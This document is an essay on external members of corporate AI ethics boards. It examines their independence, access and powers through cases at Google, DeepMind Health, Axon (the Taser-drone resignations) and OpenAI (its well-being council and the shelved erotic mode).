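# External members on corporate AI ethics boards and the conditions for their effectiveness

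## The ways outsiders join AI oversight, and what counts as an effect

An external member is someone who helps oversee a company's artificial intelligence (AI) without working for the company. Some external members sit on ethics boards that advise managers about new products. Others study a company's systems from a university, hold a seat on a board of directors or a trust, or, since 2026, test AI models inside the company's offices. The record is mixed. Google's 2019 ethics council lasted about a week, and the board that advised Axon, the maker of Tasers, lost nine of its eleven members at once in 2022. Meta, however, still funds an Oversight Board that can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. People who accept such posts usually hope to change what the company does, while critics suspect that the company mainly wants to benefit from their reputations. Each side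 is right in some cases, depending on the conditions under which external members work.

A company's own staff know its AI systems far better than outsiders do, but one reason to involve outsiders is that staff have incentives to release those systems. An engineer who finds a fault in a model the week before launch has a salary, perhaps shares, and a manager with a deadline, all of which favour shipping. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw and the research lead threatens dismissal if the engineer speaks up. Competition between companies adds to the pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that races to market and, when it has to test for safety, writes the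 rules and marks the results itself. An outsider may have no stake in the launch, which is why *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a decision should challenge it before the company makes it.

Outsiders also bring credibility, as well as knowledge that the company lacks. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, a guide from a consultancy that works with companies on this kind of governance, lists both as advantages of an external board. Outsiders can also review material that a company cannot make public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outside evaluators,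 who publish their conclusions.

Wade and Yokoi (2022), of the business school IMD, suggest that instead of setting up an ethics board, a company could train all its employees to make ethical choices and hire for that ability. This would spread ethical knowledge through the company but would not change employees' salaries, shares or deadlines.

### Four arrangements

An advisory board is a group of outsiders whose recommendations the company may ignore. In an academic partnership, university researchers study a company's systems or data with its cooperation. An outside board seat is held by a non-employee on a body with legal power over the company, such as its board of directors. This category also includes seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Meta's Oversight Board, though the two bodies' powers differ considerably. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing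 access inside an AI company. At its fullest, this access is close to an employee's. The table gives the usual terms, but individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can decide | What the outsider can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | The company | The company, or nobody | What the company chooses to show | Nothing binding | What the charter or a non-disclosure agreement allows |
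| Academic partnership | The company and the researchers, by agreement | The university, a funder or the company | The data or systems named in the agreement | Research methods, within the agreement | Findings, on terms that vary by agreement |
| Outside board or trustee seat | Shareholders, sitting members or the founding documents | The company, or a trust that it funds | Board papers, largely from management | Whatever the body's legal powers cover | Usually little; Meta's board publishes rulings |
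| Embedded evaluator | The company chooses the organisation | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | From a defined set of systems up to roughly what staff see | Nothing binding | Findings, often after a delay or redaction |

Most of these outsiders see only what the company decides to show them. Few have an information right, which entitles them to see documents, data, systems or staff without depending on management's goodwill in each case. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on outside testing and finds that developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. A slide presentation twice a year gives an adviser less access than any of the proposals in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which range from sampling a model's answers over an ordinary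 software connection to secure facilities where an assessor can verify the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

Embedded evaluators can have extensive access to a company without binding authority, which is the power to make decisions the company must follow. Anthropic, for example, has started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators of this kind can observe and warn but cannot stop anything.

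A publication right lets an outsider publish findings without the company's approval, but companies often keep some control by redacting passages before a report comes out or by delaying it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay is reasonable when a finding describes a flaw that an attacker could use, but a company that sets the length of the delay can also hold criticism until after a launch.

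### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They drew on documents, earlier research and the boards that existed by early 2023. They did not measure effects, so their statements about what would reduce risk are reasoned expectations. They also say that no single design suits every company.

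**Responsibilities.** A board could advise the company's directors, oversee model releases and publications, support risk assessments, review risk management in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. The choice affects how much an outsider can change. Schuett and colleagues consider a model's release one of the most important moments to intervene. A board that advises the directors depends on them caring about risk, since it usually cannot force them to act. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the company's own teams may check less thoroughly if they rely on the board's review, which is most harmful when the board has time only for a quick look.

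**Legal structure.** Schuett and colleagues define an external board as one that stands outside the company and works for it under a contract. An internal board consists of employees, and senior management can disband it. Meta built the most elaborate external board: the company funds a trust, the trust funds a separate limited liability company, and that company contracts the individuals who rule on cases. Schuett and colleagues expect external boards to be more independent and credible, but slower to get information or to understand how the company works. Employees on an internal board hear more, but they have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. BSR describes a hybrid in which a fixed group of staff consults outside experts as needed. This helps with access to information, but the staff decide when to consult the experts.

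**Membership.** The company's directors can appoint the first members, as Axon's did, or hand the task to a formation committee, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues prefer that the ethics board choose later members itself, because a company that keeps filling the seats can shift the board's direction over time. They argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the member's position on a substantive question. Most boards have between ten and twenty members, and a single conflict of interest matters more on a small board.

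None of the external boards examined appeared to require full-time work, and Axon's held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 for a member who attended both, and also covered travel. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Senior members can get management's attention more easily, but a company can also use a famous member's glamour in its publicity.

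**Decision-making.** Voting rules can determine whether a board ever acts. A very high quorum, the number of members who must be present for a vote, biases a board towards doing nothing, and a board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. It matters more whether the board's decisions are binding. An external board can have binding authority if both sides agree to it in their contract, which might also let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority that the ethics board reached. Even then, the worst legal consequence if the company refuses to comply is liability for breach of contract.

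Boards without binding authority can still put pressure on a company. They can publish their advice, and members can resign or threaten to. Employees may leave in sympathy, which hurts a company that struggles to hire, and shareholders may press the directors. All of these work through embarrassment or loss, and most depend on people outside the board knowing about the disagreement, so a board bound to secrecy starts with much less influence.

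Schuett and colleagues think that boards with binding powers would probably be more effective, and they expect many companies to refuse them for that reason. In 2023 they knew of one AI ethics board with such powers, Meta's. Wade and Yokoi hold that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. Meta has done so for a narrow class of decisions, individual rulings on content, but this isn't evidence that a company would accept a veto over the launch of a product its revenue depends on.

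**Resources.** A company that funds a board directly can use the next payment as leverage. Schuett and colleagues therefore favour indirect funding, such as Meta's payments into a trust several years in advance. When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year, while other boards had almost no money.

Information is harder to secure. An external board has only public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues note that the company may withhold facts, stress some over others or misdescribe them, intentionally or not. It may also send documents late, or send very long ones with the important part deep inside. They suggest that members request documents themselves, get to know a few trusted employees, check management's account against the internal auditors', and bring in help, such as university researchers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.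 These steps take time, and a member who attends two meetings a year has very little, so part-time advisers have the greatest need for a right to information.

### The parts of independence

Independence means freedom from ties of money, appointment, career or friendship that would make an outsider favour the company. An outsider can have any combination of these ties, and so can be independent in some respects but not others.

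Equity is the clearest tie, because an adviser with shares gains when the launch goes well. A fee gives an adviser less interest in the company's success but more reason to stay on good terms with whoever renews the contract. Wade and Yokoi ask whether paid members will challenge the company that pays them. BSR reports that, in its experience, paying members has not led to conflicts of interest or worse results, and that pay lets people take part who could not otherwise afford to. BSR gives no data and earns its living from the companies that set up such boards, so its report is limited evidence about conflicts and results, though its point about who can afford to serve still holds.

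The power to appoint and remove an overseer is another tie, even where no money changes hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the matter to who can fire the overseer and who pays the pension. A person with neither fee nor shares can still be tied to the company if a job there is a realistic next step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols; a cooling-off period is normally a compulsory wait before moving between two roles that might conflict. Social ties are the hardest to regulate, because AI research is a small field and the people most competent to judge a laboratory have often studied or published with its staff.

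A disclosure form that covers only money can clear an adviser who has other ties to the company and flag one whose only tie is a fee. Ruth Keller, an invented example, is a statistician who owns no shares in the company she advises and has declined its fee. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, and someone in Keller's position would easily pass the financial part of that test. But the chief executive picked her and decides every year whether she stays, two of her doctoral students have applied to the company's research laboratory, and the head of that laboratory was her co-author for ten years. A colleague on the same board accepts $15,000 a year, has a three-year term that the company cannot cut short, is close to retirement and knows nobody in the industry. He would fail a strict test on fees but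 pass tests on tenure, career interests and personal ties.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's rule that a separate team, with its own managers and budget, must check software that astronauts' lives depend on. The rule requires all three because one kind of separation is not enough. Few AI companies require their advisers to be similarly independent.

### Councils that oversee and councils that help to sell

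Some advisory boards have no oversight task, and their names do not always make this clear. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with eleven members, including two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defense. Its stated job is to help the company "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies and to deepen partnerships with government. The same announcement mentions a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a lucrative market.

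A council of this kind is not improper, and some of its advice may well concern safety, since its remit includes standards for responsible use. But its members are not overseers. If the council works as intended, the company does more business with government, and a member who regularly advised against projects would be doing a different job from the one described. One member, Richard Fontaine, also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the council began, so he was helping the company find uses for its models while serving on a body that is supposed to hold it to its mission. What a council's members are asked to do is a better guide to its purpose than who they are, because the list of distinguished names would look much the same whether the council was set up to oversee the company or to help it find business.

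### Window dressing and the counterfactual test

Window dressing is the use of outsiders to gain credibility without any effect on decisions. The test is whether any decision would have been different without the outsiders, regardless of the company's motives. A company may set up a board for publicity and then find that it has to listen, while a sincere company may learn nothing from its board.

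Suppose a board advises a company to delay a model by a month to fix a flaw, and the company does so. The board had a large effect if the company was about to release the model, but none if the engineers had already planned the delay. The minutes could be the same in both cases, so an observer has to guess what the company would have done without the advice.

Public information makes guesses about a board's influence less accurate. A manager who drops a project after an adviser privately objects has no reason to announce it, since that would reveal that the company had considered something dubious, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the adviser from mentioning it. Newspapers do report resignations in protest. Wade and Yokoi note that Axon's board led the company to rethink several new ventures before the break in 2022, but the break is what most people remember. Some influence goes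 unrecorded even inside the company, because when staff never propose a product that they know the board would oppose, there is no advice or decision on file. All this makes boards look less useful than they are. However, companies and members who do talk about their work tend to choose flattering episodes, which creates a bias in the other direction.

Better records would give outside readers stronger evidence of a board's influence than its membership list does. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how many decisions people challenged and how many changed afterwards, and they consider the second number more informative than a count of projects stopped. Each challenge has to be recorded before the decision, or it shows only that somebody was heard. According to Wade and Yokoi, the drug maker Merck must explain in writing any decision by its leadership to reject the advice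 of its digital ethics panel. Neither record would establish what a company would have done without the challenge or advice. Managers could also inflate the count of changed decisions with small concessions, and it would omit products that nobody dared to propose.

The suspicion that boards are window dressing resembles the charge of "ethics washing", that technology companies use talk of ethics to look responsible. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy alternative for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. This widens the test of a board's effect to include decisions outside the company. A board that changes no company decision might still do harm if legislators see it and conclude that they can wait. Wagner gives examples of ethical language used in place of legal duties, though he does not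 trace any abandoned law to the existence of a board.

He also proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical work from superficial work. Three concern the process: early and regular participation by outsiders, a mechanism for independent external oversight, and openness about why decisions were made. The other three require stable and justified standards, respect for fundamental rights, and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law. The criteria are sensible, but none requires that the external overseers be able to change anything, so a company could meet all six and still ignore its board's advice.

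Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is increasing but warns against "ethics bashing", in which critics respond to hollow ethics boards by treating ethics itself as a communications strategy. She sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into competing policies, and its value does not depend on any particular board or scheme of self-regulation. Her argument does not show that ethics boards work, but it does give a reason to judge each one by what it does, because someone who assumes that every board is a façade could not count even a changed decision as evidence against that view. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues instead that attacks on AI can become a way for the rest of society to avoid responsibility for the values these systems absorb.

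### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports from AI companies address the question most directly. They can show that a board with certain powers once stopped a product, or that a company withheld a document from its advisers, and how it happened, step by step. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that outsiders never matter. Cases cannot give a success rate, because failures are better known than successes and there is no matching company without outsiders to compare against.

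A formal model assumes what a company and an outsider each want and know, then derives what they would do. This can explain why a company might withhold information from an adviser even when nobody there means harm, and which rule change would alter that choice. No derivation can establish whether real managers resemble the ones in the model.

Company boards and medical committees have had outside members for far longer than AI laboratories have, and researchers can compare many of them at once. These comparisons are hard to interpret because outsiders are not appointed at random. A firm may appoint independent directors because it is in trouble, which makes them look useless, while a well-run firm may welcome them because it has little to hide, which makes them look effective. The directors may have caused neither result. They also have legal powers that AI advisers lack, so findings about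 directors may not apply to advisers.

Experiments deal with the problem of chance directly by randomly assigning some people to be chosen or paid by the party whose work they judge, and comparing their judgements with those of people who have no such tie. Any difference between the groups can then be attributed to the tie. But the payments are usually small and the sessions short, and an experiment can't reproduce a ten-year friendship or the hope of a job. Experiments are therefore good evidence that a tie can bias judgement, and in which direction, but much weaker evidence of how much it biases a professor on a company's ethics board.

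## Four advisory boards: Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and OpenAI

Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and OpenAI each set up an advisory board between 2016 and 2025, and enough is public about all four to trace their histories from the start. None had binding authority. The boards differed greatly in how much of the company's work members saw and in what members could publish.

### Google's external council, 2019

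Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company had published principles for its AI work the year before, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and it now wanted outside views on hard cases such as face recognition. It chose the eight members itself and planned four meetings for 2019, the first in April. The members would have had no power over products, though they could have shared general lessons in their own work, and Google intended to publish a summary of the discussions. With four meetings to cover all of Google's AI, they would have depended heavily on the company's choice of agenda.

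Employees objected to two of the appointees. More than two thousand signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived the dispute over military work. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on Twitter on 30 March that he would not serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

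The members never gave any advice, so nobody can tell how Google would have treated it. The case is better evidence about how members are appointed. Google picked them itself, and its employees, whose work it needs every day, made it back down.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, gave its reviewers much more to do. Its health division was building Streams, an app that alerts hospital doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. For this work, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave it the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. They met about four times a year to examine the division's work, and DeepMind gave them a budget to commission their own checks, including an outside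 audit of data security. They published an annual report but could not stop a project.

The first report came out in July 2017, the same week Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in how it shared the records. The reviewers found the original agreement between the hospital and DeepMind unclear and thought the company should have done more to explain itself to patients. Their second report, in June 2018, dealt with the company behind the app. They asked how DeepMind Health meant to make money and how far it could resist if its parent company, Alphabet, ordered it to break a promise. They also warned that it could gain too much power over hospitals through its control of their data systems.

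Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. A spokesperson said the review panel had been a structure for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global effort, and the panel ended. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that there had also been disagreements over the panel's access to information and its powers. The panel could be ended without anyone rejecting its advice. The reviewers' criticisms remain public because they were free to publish them, but that freedom gave them no say in a reorganisation that bore directly on the question they had just asked.

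### Axon's board at work, 2018 to 2021

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and the software in which police store evidence. It set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on new products, and stated from the start that approving them would not be the board's role. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members, who then proposed and ratified others. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreement. About forty organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, sent the new board an open letter asking it to rule out live face recognition on body cameras, arguing that no safeguard could make it acceptable.

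The members who did join had a lot of access to the company. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended meetings, and engineers answered detailed written questions. In its first year the board received all the information it asked for. Axon had also promised, in a set of operating principles, to describe the data behind its algorithms, explain how people might misuse them, and talk to the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Employees could take their concerns to a named board member outside the company. These arrangements came close to giving the board a right to information, although they depended on Axon keeping its promise.

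Despite these terms, members had little time to discuss Axon's products at the early meetings because the company presented them so thoroughly. In one case, members learned of a development shortly before the meeting where they were to debate it. Axon then began sending short videos in advance and timing meetings to fit its product schedule. It also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board, and paid it $20,000 towards the cost. Barry Friedman, a law professor who directs the centre, sat on the board and later chaired it.

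The non-disclosure agreements barred members from discussing a product until Axon made it public. If Axon dropped the product before then, the restriction remained. The members considered this a reasonable condition for getting candid answers, and perhaps it was, but it also prevents them from describing any unannounced product that Axon abandoned on their advice. They wrote only in general terms that their discussions seemed to have changed which products Axon developed.

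The Axon board's best-known success concerned face recognition. In June 2019 it advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people, for its body cameras or evidence software. The technology was too unreliable, and it made more errors with women and people of colour. Axon agreed. It is hard to judge how much the advice changed, because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so the company gave up little by agreeing. Still, some people in and around policing were discussing the feature, so it mattered that the country's largest maker of body cameras publicly refused to develop it rather than simply having no plans to.

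The board's advice on products that Axon did intend to sell is stronger evidence. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* describes two cases from 2020. Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars and its first product to read number plates automatically. Axon also had a tool that let the public capture social media posts and submit them to the police. After the board raised concerns about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, Axon disconnected the tool from the platform on which police collect material from the public. Members later described this as a withdrawal of the tool, which sounds like a larger change than a disconnection. Both accounts come from people who had reason to want the board to have mattered, but they name specific products and changes, which is more than most companies or advisers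 offer.

The board had also told Axon to treat the communities that police serve, not only police departments, as its customers. Axon responded by creating a community coalition and hiring a vice president of community impact. She came from the Policing Project, so in following the board's advice Axon also gained a new personal tie to the board's staff.

### A year of review and a vote against the Taser drone

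In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The nine board members who later resigned co-wrote it, so it presents one side of the dispute, though Axon confirmed in its announcement that a majority had voted against the plan.

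The board quickly dismissed some uses, such as crowd control and border patrol, and concentrated on the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet. When officers cannot safely get that close to a person with a weapon, they often shoot, and a Taser on a drone might save that person's life. The board first designed a pilot programme with all the safeguards it thought appropriate, then voted on whether Axon should run it. This order was sensible because Axon could not answer a vote against the pilot by offering another safeguard.

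Under the safeguards, a human would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Elected legislators would authorise the programme, police would publish a review of each use, and Axon could disable the drones of a customer that misused them. Members also wanted to know whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, and Axon paid for a social scientist to review the research. Only three of the studies examined cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. Incidents then decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, but the Tasers were not assigned at random.

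In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was justified under these conditions. The majority accepted that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but had doubts about the police. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Many of them enforce their own rules poorly, and officers who lose a job at one agency for misconduct often find work at another. Axon could vet the few agencies in a pilot, but if the pilot succeeded, the company would sell to many more.

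Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones after all, for a use that the board had never evaluated. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith proposed installing drones in schools, where a remote operator, guided by the school's cameras, could fly one at an attacker. Board members heard about the plan the week it was announced. *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that Friedman called them to an emergency meeting late on the Tuesday, two days before the announcement. They urged Smith to wait, but he went ahead. Friedman told The Record, in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, that the board had not even had a chance to explain its vote to Smith.

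Until then, Axon had cooperated closely with the board, answering questions for a year, funding research and agreeing to a public report on the outcome. But it broke its promise to consult the board first, and the members had no way to enforce it.

### The resignations and the chief executive's defence

The board's members at first stayed on and agreed on a statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", which Axon published on Twitter shortly after its own announcement. On 6 June nine members resigned. They explained in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had gone ahead without consulting them, with a plan that relied on the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Mecole Jordan-McBride, who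 had voted for the police pilot, also resigned, so the resignations were about more than Axon overruling the majority.

Accounts differ on the size of Axon's board in 2022. It had eleven members in 2019, and some later writers repeat that figure for 2022, while the Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives thirteen. Twelve is the best-supported number, because the votes add up to twelve and the former members, in their considered account of January 2023, wrote that nine of twelve had left.

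Smith defended himself in the Associated Press reports that make up Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, arguing that people would consider the idea seriously only while they still felt the pain of Uvalde, and that in six months they would think more about what could go wrong. He denied ignoring the board, saying that people can listen and still disagree, and that the final decision was his. He took the published dissent as a credit to Axon, saying "our board is not a whitewash". After the resignations, he regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. He told Government Fleet that the school drone was "an idea, not a product".

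This is partly fair, since a company does not have to obey its advisory board, and one that publishes its advisers' objections along with its own plan is not hiding them. But the distinction between an idea and a product helps Smith less than he suggests. In its operating principles, Axon promised the board an opportunity to discuss a risky technology while the company was still considering it, and the school plan was well past that point when Smith announced it with a possible delivery date. His argument about timing also counts against him, because a plan that people will accept only while they are in shock particularly needs advisers who can slow it down.

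Axon paused the project on the day of the resignations. The resignations probably had an effect, since Smith was still defending the plan on 3 June despite the board's vote in May, its private pleas and its public dissent. But people outside the board were objecting too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged its supporters to ask Smith hard questions in a public session on Reddit (EFF, 2022), and the press coverage was hostile. The nine resignations gave this criticism a great deal of authority, but they would probably have achieved less without outside attention.

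The members could do this only once. Axon disbanded the rest of the board, and the Policing Project gave up its staffing role, so when Axon returned to the subject, nobody who had studied it for a year still had access to the company's plans.

### Axon without the board, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, published a year later, found that an Axon executive vice president led the new council, that its operating principles were not public, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The company would not make council members available for interviews or say whether they were advising on the drone. In *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, Axon calls the council independent and says it sees a limited number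 of early-stage products each year. Axon has since released a year-end report for 2023. The former board also lacked the time to review every product, but it had outside staff and a public list of the company's obligations to it.

The pause on the drone was short. By January 2023 Smith was presenting partnerships with drone companies at an Axon conference and talking to teachers and school boards about the idea. He told Police Magazine that about 60% of the public supported sending in a non-lethal drone or robot against a mass shooter and 17% opposed it. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that held Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote for ending the project. Axon replied that, by its own estimate, police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share its analysis when The Markup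 asked. In September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale, and a spokesperson said the concept was at an early stage, with most interest coming from public safety. The board's resistance may have delayed the drone, but so may the difficulty of building one that works, since, as Friedman had pointed out, drones cannot fly through closed doors.

The success on face recognition lasted six years. Axon had kept researching the technology in its laboratories, and in December 2025 it began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. According to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado, the body cameras of about 50 officers compared faces with watch lists of some 7,000 people. Officers were not shown any matches during the trial, and staff analysed the results later at the station. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch, and said the technology had become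 much more accurate.

The board's own advice left room for that argument. The 2018 open letter had asked Axon to refuse the technology permanently. The board instead advised Axon to wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for every group, and left open whether it could ever be acceptable. A conditional refusal was probably easier for Axon to accept in 2019, but somebody would later have to judge whether the company had met the conditions, and by 2025 the board no longer existed. Axon itself acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had also wanted evidence of benefits and an open democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Friedman found neither in Edmonton, where the police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the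 day they announced the trial.

One obstacle the board described in 2019 was that a body camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning through a whole shift. In October 2026, Axon announced a new camera with a longer battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). Axon promotes it for tasks such as reading licences and documents. Hardware will limit the features Axon can add next less than it did when the board gave its advice.

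### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists specialists in subjects such as child development and digital mental health treatment, who are to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI states that it remains responsible for its decisions. It promises the council regular check-ins and meetings with staff, but no right to see documents or to publish. Before introducing the council, OpenAI had informally consulted some of the members about parental controls that it already wanted to build for ChatGPT. They helped it choose which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the message that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

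Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the council reacted when OpenAI briefed it on the plan in January 2026. The members objected unanimously. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get around the age check. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council that it meant to go ahead regardless.

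The launch, first planned for December 2025, had already slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again without setting a new date. It wanted to work on other products first and admitted to internal concerns and technical problems, but insisted that it would still release the feature. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely and would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

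Someone who knew only about the unanimous objection in January and the shelved product in March would probably credit the council. Yet several other pressures worked in the same direction:

- **The age check.** OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age, and at times it took about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that rate could let some 12 million of them through.
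- **Training.** OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers trained them on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- **Staff.** Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Others had warned of compulsive use and of chats that displace real relationships.
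- **Investors.** Some saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation, especially after Grok, a rival chatbot, had generated child sexual abuse material.
- **Lawsuits.** OpenAI faced at least eight suits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

Journalists weigh these pressures differently. The Next Web suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* credits investors and internal teams but not the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* names all three groups in its headline.

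When the council gave its advice only in private, OpenAI kept to its plan. The Journal's story appeared after the postponement in early March, so publicity about the objection cannot explain that delay, but it could have contributed to the decision later in the month. By then investors and staff could read that the company's own experts had warned, in a memorable phrase, of suicides. If that moved them, the council had an effect, but through a leak rather than the meetings OpenAI had set up for it.

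OpenAI's stated reason for waiting is also weak evidence that the council influenced the decision, because emotional attachment was the main concern of the council but not of the investors. However, staff had raised similar concerns, and a company that drops a product for commercial reasons may still prefer to talk about research.

The postponement and the indefinite hold probably have different causes. An age check that fails for about one minor in eight is enough reason to postpone a product meant only for adults, whatever the advisers think. But OpenAI could respond to that failure by repairing the check, so the failure does not by itself explain why the company would wait for years of research on attachment. The council is therefore more likely to have influenced the hold than the postponement, though nobody outside OpenAI can separate its influence from that of staff and investors.

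### What cases that became public can show

The disputes at three of these companies became public because Google's employees organised a petition, nine of Axon's advisers resigned, and somebody told a newspaper about OpenAI's briefing. The DeepMind reviewers, by contrast, had permission to publish their criticisms. These four cases can't show how often such boards succeed, because they mostly leave out boards that worked quietly, whether management followed their advice or ignored it.

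The same selection occurs within the OpenAI case. OpenAI described how its advisers improved the parental controls, while the public learned about the erotic mode from the press. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would have a very different impression of the council from someone who read only the press coverage.

Axon's changes to Fleet 3 suggest that advisory boards can affect a product. Its drone announcement shows that a company can give its advisers good access to information and still not consult them when it matters. DeepMind's reviewers could publish, but their panel was disbanded anyway.

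Axon's decisions can also be compared with one another. The board worked under the same operating principles in 2019 and in 2022, and much the same people ran the company, though several board members had changed. Axon followed the advice on face matching, for which it had no product under way, and on number plates, where it could adopt the recommendations and still sell the cameras. It did not follow the advice on the drone, a project Friedman called one of Smith's dreams. Smith had described a drone that stops a shooting at a daycare centre in a book published in 2019. Three decisions are a small sample, but they fit the simple explanation that Axon followed its board's advice when it had little to lose by doing so.

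## Partnerships between companies and university researchers

The value of an academic partnership depends mainly on who controls the data and publication. An adviser can succeed privately by talking a company out of a bad product, but a university researcher aims to publish findings and leaves other people to decide what to do about them. If the company chose the data or could have stopped publication, readers have less reason to trust the findings, however good the researcher is.

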